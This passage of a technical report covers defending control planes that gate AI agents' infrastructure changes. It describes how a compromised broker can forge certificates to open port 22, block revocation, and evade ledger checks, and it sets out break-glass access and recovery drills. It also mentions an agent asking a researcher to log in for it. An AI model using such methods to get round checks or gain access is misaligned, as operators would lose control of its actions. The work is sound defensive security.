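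Every signature in the ledger is genuine, including the approvals. The trick works because the outcome record in He and Yu's broker design refers to the certificate only by its identifier and nonce. In their earlier design, the record contained the whole certificate, so the broker's signature would have covered port 22. Outside witnesses would not help, because the ledger held the false certificate from the start.

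The broker's role and any bans at the target still limit the damage. If the broker also checked the human approvers' signatures itself, it would refuse the change, because they signed for port 443. Otherwise, the change would probably go unnoticed until someone compared the ledger with the cloud provider's log, and they would catch it only if the comparison included the port number. If the comparison runs once an hour, port 22 could stay open for more than an hour.

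An attacker who controls a broker can already ignore revocation, and one who also controls the revocation service can block everyone else. For example, the attacker could open port 22 and then advance the revocation epoch every few seconds. The honest brokers would reject each certificate as out of date, including one to close the port. Staff would soon notice the refusals but might mistake them for an ordinary fault. The compromised broker can falsify its own records, so the cloud provider's log is the best evidence of an attack.

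The control plane's own emergency controls may not work either. In He and Yu's Sovereign Assurance Boundary, the revocation controller manages both suspensions and epochs, so this attacker could interfere with both. The attacker remains limited to the compromised broker's role, but somebody has to disable that role at AWS and end its sessions, using an account that the administrators of the broker and the revocation service don't control. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article, similarly recommends that agents controlling physical equipment have a manual stop that works independently of the agent and that anyone present can use.

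A slow response matters most for irreversible changes. A broker handling 240 requests a second, the rate He and Yu's prototype reached on AWS, could make 144,000 changes in ten minutes. *The Law of Stop* argues that the law should limit what an agent can do irreversibly before a stop takes effect, because stopping a trading agent cannot undo a completed trade. In a control plane, the target has to enforce such limits, since a compromised broker would ignore its own. For example, a storage service could keep deleted backups for a week, provided the broker's role can't shorten that period.

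### What failing closed costs

Suppose every change needs the admission service, policy engine, broker, ledger and revocation service, and each works 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, all five work at once for

0.999⁵ = 0.995

of the time, or 99.5%. A control plane that fails closed would therefore refuse changes for about 44 hours a year. Validators, telemetry sources and the cloud's identity service would add to this.

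Spare copies can remove most of the delay. If each service has two copies that fail independently, both are down for about 32 seconds a year, and the five services together cause less than three minutes of downtime a year. But this calculation doesn't hold if one bad policy crashes both copies.

An attacker can also cause a stoppage. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) describes a system that halts agents when a machine can't renew its attestation. The paper warns that anyone who can keep a zone cut off from the attestation service can halt every agent in it, and recommends several network routes to the service. With only one route, an attacker could block repairs during a break-in elsewhere.

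When fresh revocation data is missing, He and Yu's Sovereign Assurance Boundary fails closed only for actions at levels L3 and L4. Agents can keep restarting stateless services, though perhaps with revoked certificates. Their prototype broker is stricter and refuses certificates at every level when the data is missing. Fatmi also allows the system to defer a request when it can't reach a decision. The agent then doesn't have to start again after a short interruption, but the control plane should repeat all the checks before it acts.

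After two outages in late 2025, Cloudflare adopted another approach, which it calls "fail stale". If a system can't read a new configuration, it keeps using the last one that worked. A policy engine could do the same when it can't read a new release, although any flaw the release was meant to fix would remain. The broker should not keep relying on old revocation data, because an attacker who blocked updates could then keep using revoked certificates.

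### When refusing an action is dangerous

Failing closed works well when doing nothing is safe. During the Google outage, most existing work could continue. But BTW Media points out that applications without a control plane run into trouble when they need a new machine, a credential or a switch to a backup system. Refusal is also dangerous when a job is half finished. Suppose an agent opens port 443 to a supplier for an hour, and the admission service fails during that time. If the broker refuses the request to close the port, the service behind it stays exposed.

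A small set of pre-approved actions can cover cases where a trusted component fails. In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) describe an authorisation layer for robots that rejects ordinary actions when it can't check them. A separate policy could still let the robot stop moving, release a dangerous grip, return to a marked safe position or ask a person for help. They warn that a controller must never carry out the language model's raw request just because the authorisation program has crashed.

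For the firewall, a small independent program could remove each temporary rule when it expires. Its credential would allow it only to remove rules from sg-01. It would take the rule and the expiry time from the original certificate, so the agent could not change either one later. Other possible fallbacks are pausing a software rollout and stopping an agent.

A fallback can do harm too. Closing port 443 too early could take an online shop offline, so the program that closes the port belongs in the TCB for availability. The owner needs to check each fallback on each system.

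Sometimes it is unsafe either to stop an agent or to let it continue under old rules, as when the agent monitors hospital patients. The hospital then needs a way to monitor patients without the agent. *The Law of Stop* finds that the emergency and recovery rules it examines do not require such a backup.

### Emergency access inside or outside the normal path

Break-glass access lets people act when the normal approval process is too slow or has failed. He and Yu's Sovereign Assurance Boundary keeps emergencies inside the normal path but requires narrower permissions, shorter-lived certificates and a review afterwards. Their Sovereign Execution Broker excludes emergency access from its security theorem. The broker carries out an operator's signed override if a separate emergency policy allows it, then raises an alert and records the change.

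The main argument for the inside path is that people are prone to mistakes in emergencies. An engineer woken at three in the morning may type the wrong address range, and the normal checks might catch it. Emergency accounts also attract thieves and can tempt dishonest staff. The system can keep the checks without keeping the ordinary permissions. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) handles emergency access to health records when the patient can't give consent. It uses verified evidence of the emergency to work out how much to disclose, then requests authorisation for that disclosure.

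The outside path is useful because the control plane itself may be broken. Cloudflare protects its own systems with its own security products. Its *Code Orange* (2025) reports that these controls kept engineers from reaching tools they needed during two outages, which lasted about 130 and 25 minutes. In the first, customers who were neither already logged in nor using access tokens couldn't reach the dashboard, because the login page relied on a Cloudflare product that was down. Cloudflare has since built backup authorisation routes for 18 key services.

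He and Yu's second design only partly solves this problem. It lets the operator bypass a failed admission service but not a failed broker, because the broker still has to carry out the override. To bypass the broker, the owner needs an identity that can change the target directly, which contradicts the theorem's assumption that the target accepts changes only from the broker. Agents still can't bypass the checks as long as none of them can use that identity. An everyday staff account would be a poor choice because an agent could ask the account's holder to log in for it, as Microsoft's agent asked a researcher to do.

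The owner should therefore have both. Most emergencies leave the control plane working, so staff should use the stricter inside path by default and the direct account only when that path is down. The direct account should require two people to unlock it, expire within an hour, have no control over the target's log, and trigger an alert outside the control plane.

The software company Atlassian chose to minimise emergency-only fixes and change its architecture instead. This is sensible, because an emergency route that nobody uses may have stopped working. Weekly use is also a warning sign, because the normal process may be too slow or an attacker may be causing outages to push staff onto the weaker emergency route.

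### The order of recovery

Atlassian distinguishes hard dependencies, which block recovery, from soft ones, which only slow or complicate it. A control plane could have circular hard dependencies. For example, the admission service might be unable to start without the ledger, while the ledger needs a password that the broker releases only for a valid certificate. Atlassian looked for such problems by planning how to recover its entire platform from nothing. The owner of a control plane can do the same on paper.

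After a suspected break-in, a reasonable order is:

1. Suspend admission. This stops new certificates and is easy to reverse if the alarm is false.
2. Cut off the broker's access at the target. Existing certificates, forged ones and open cloud sessions may all still work after the first step. If the broker itself is under suspicion, this step comes first.
3. Rebuild the affected machines and replace their keys, after saving copies for investigators. An attacker with the old keys could otherwise sign new ledger entries.
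4. Restore the ledger and the record of used certificates, with a new revocation epoch. Without them, the broker might accept a used certificate.
5. Re-admit pending work. Agents submit their requests again, and the admission service judges them on current evidence.
6. Review past actions, and undo any that the attacker caused.

The full review may take weeks, but part of it has to happen before the fifth step. If port 22 is still open when the admission service collects new evidence, the drift check will treat the open port as normal. Staff should therefore compare the target's current settings with a trusted earlier copy before letting agents resume.

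When a request is interrupted in KedgeFlow, as He and Yu point out, the record may show that the gateway had claimed a permission but not yet sent the request, but a process that is still running could send it later. Staff should therefore stop the old processes before checking the target for the outcome.

Their earlier incident procedure suspends the affected type of action, sends new proposals to people, cancels pending certificates and rechecks recent ones. It works better when a policy or validator is faulty than when the broker is compromised, because it relies on the broker to reject the cancelled certificates.

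### Exercises for an outside assessor

Published tests cover only part of this. He and Yu tested the broker against one kind of fault at a time. They simulated database crashes and the loss of the revocation service to avoid disrupting their live cloud systems. KedgeFlow's tests did not include restores from backup.

An assessor could run the following exercises on a copy of the control plane with a disposable target. The owner should agree on the time limits in advance. The limits below are suggestions, except for the five-second limit, which comes from He and Yu's prototype.

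| Exercise | What the assessor does | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost revocation service | Cuts off one broker and sends it a new, valid L4 certificate every second | The broker refuses them all once its revocation data is five seconds old | The broker accepts any certificate after that |
| Stolen administrator password | Uses the cluster administrator's account to open port 22 and erase the evidence | The target refuses, or an alert from outside the cluster reaches staff within 15 minutes | The port opens and no alert arrives in time |
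| Admission service and ledger | Signs a certificate for port 22 and stores one for port 443 | The broker refuses, or staff learn of the mismatch within an hour | The comparison reports that the records match |
| Broker and revocation service | Opens a port through the broker and keeps advancing the epoch | Staff cut off the broker at the target within 30 minutes, and its old credentials stop working | Staff need the revocation service to act, or an old credential still works |
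| Control plane down | Switches off the control plane and the company login system, then asks staff to close a port | Two people close it within 15 minutes, and their access expires on time | They need a system that is off, or one person can do it alone |
| Full recovery | Supplies an old backup, some used certificates and a request with an unknown outcome | The broker refuses the used certificates, and staff check the target before repeating the request | The broker accepts an old key or certificate, or makes a duplicate change |

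Recovery depends on people as much as on software. In April 2026, after smaller rehearsals, Cloudflare ran an emergency-access drill with more than 200 staff. The assessor should choose the date of a drill and run it with whoever is on call, without help from the engineers who wrote the procedure. If the team fails, the assessor should repeat the drill with different staff once the problem is fixed, because the first group will already know the answer.
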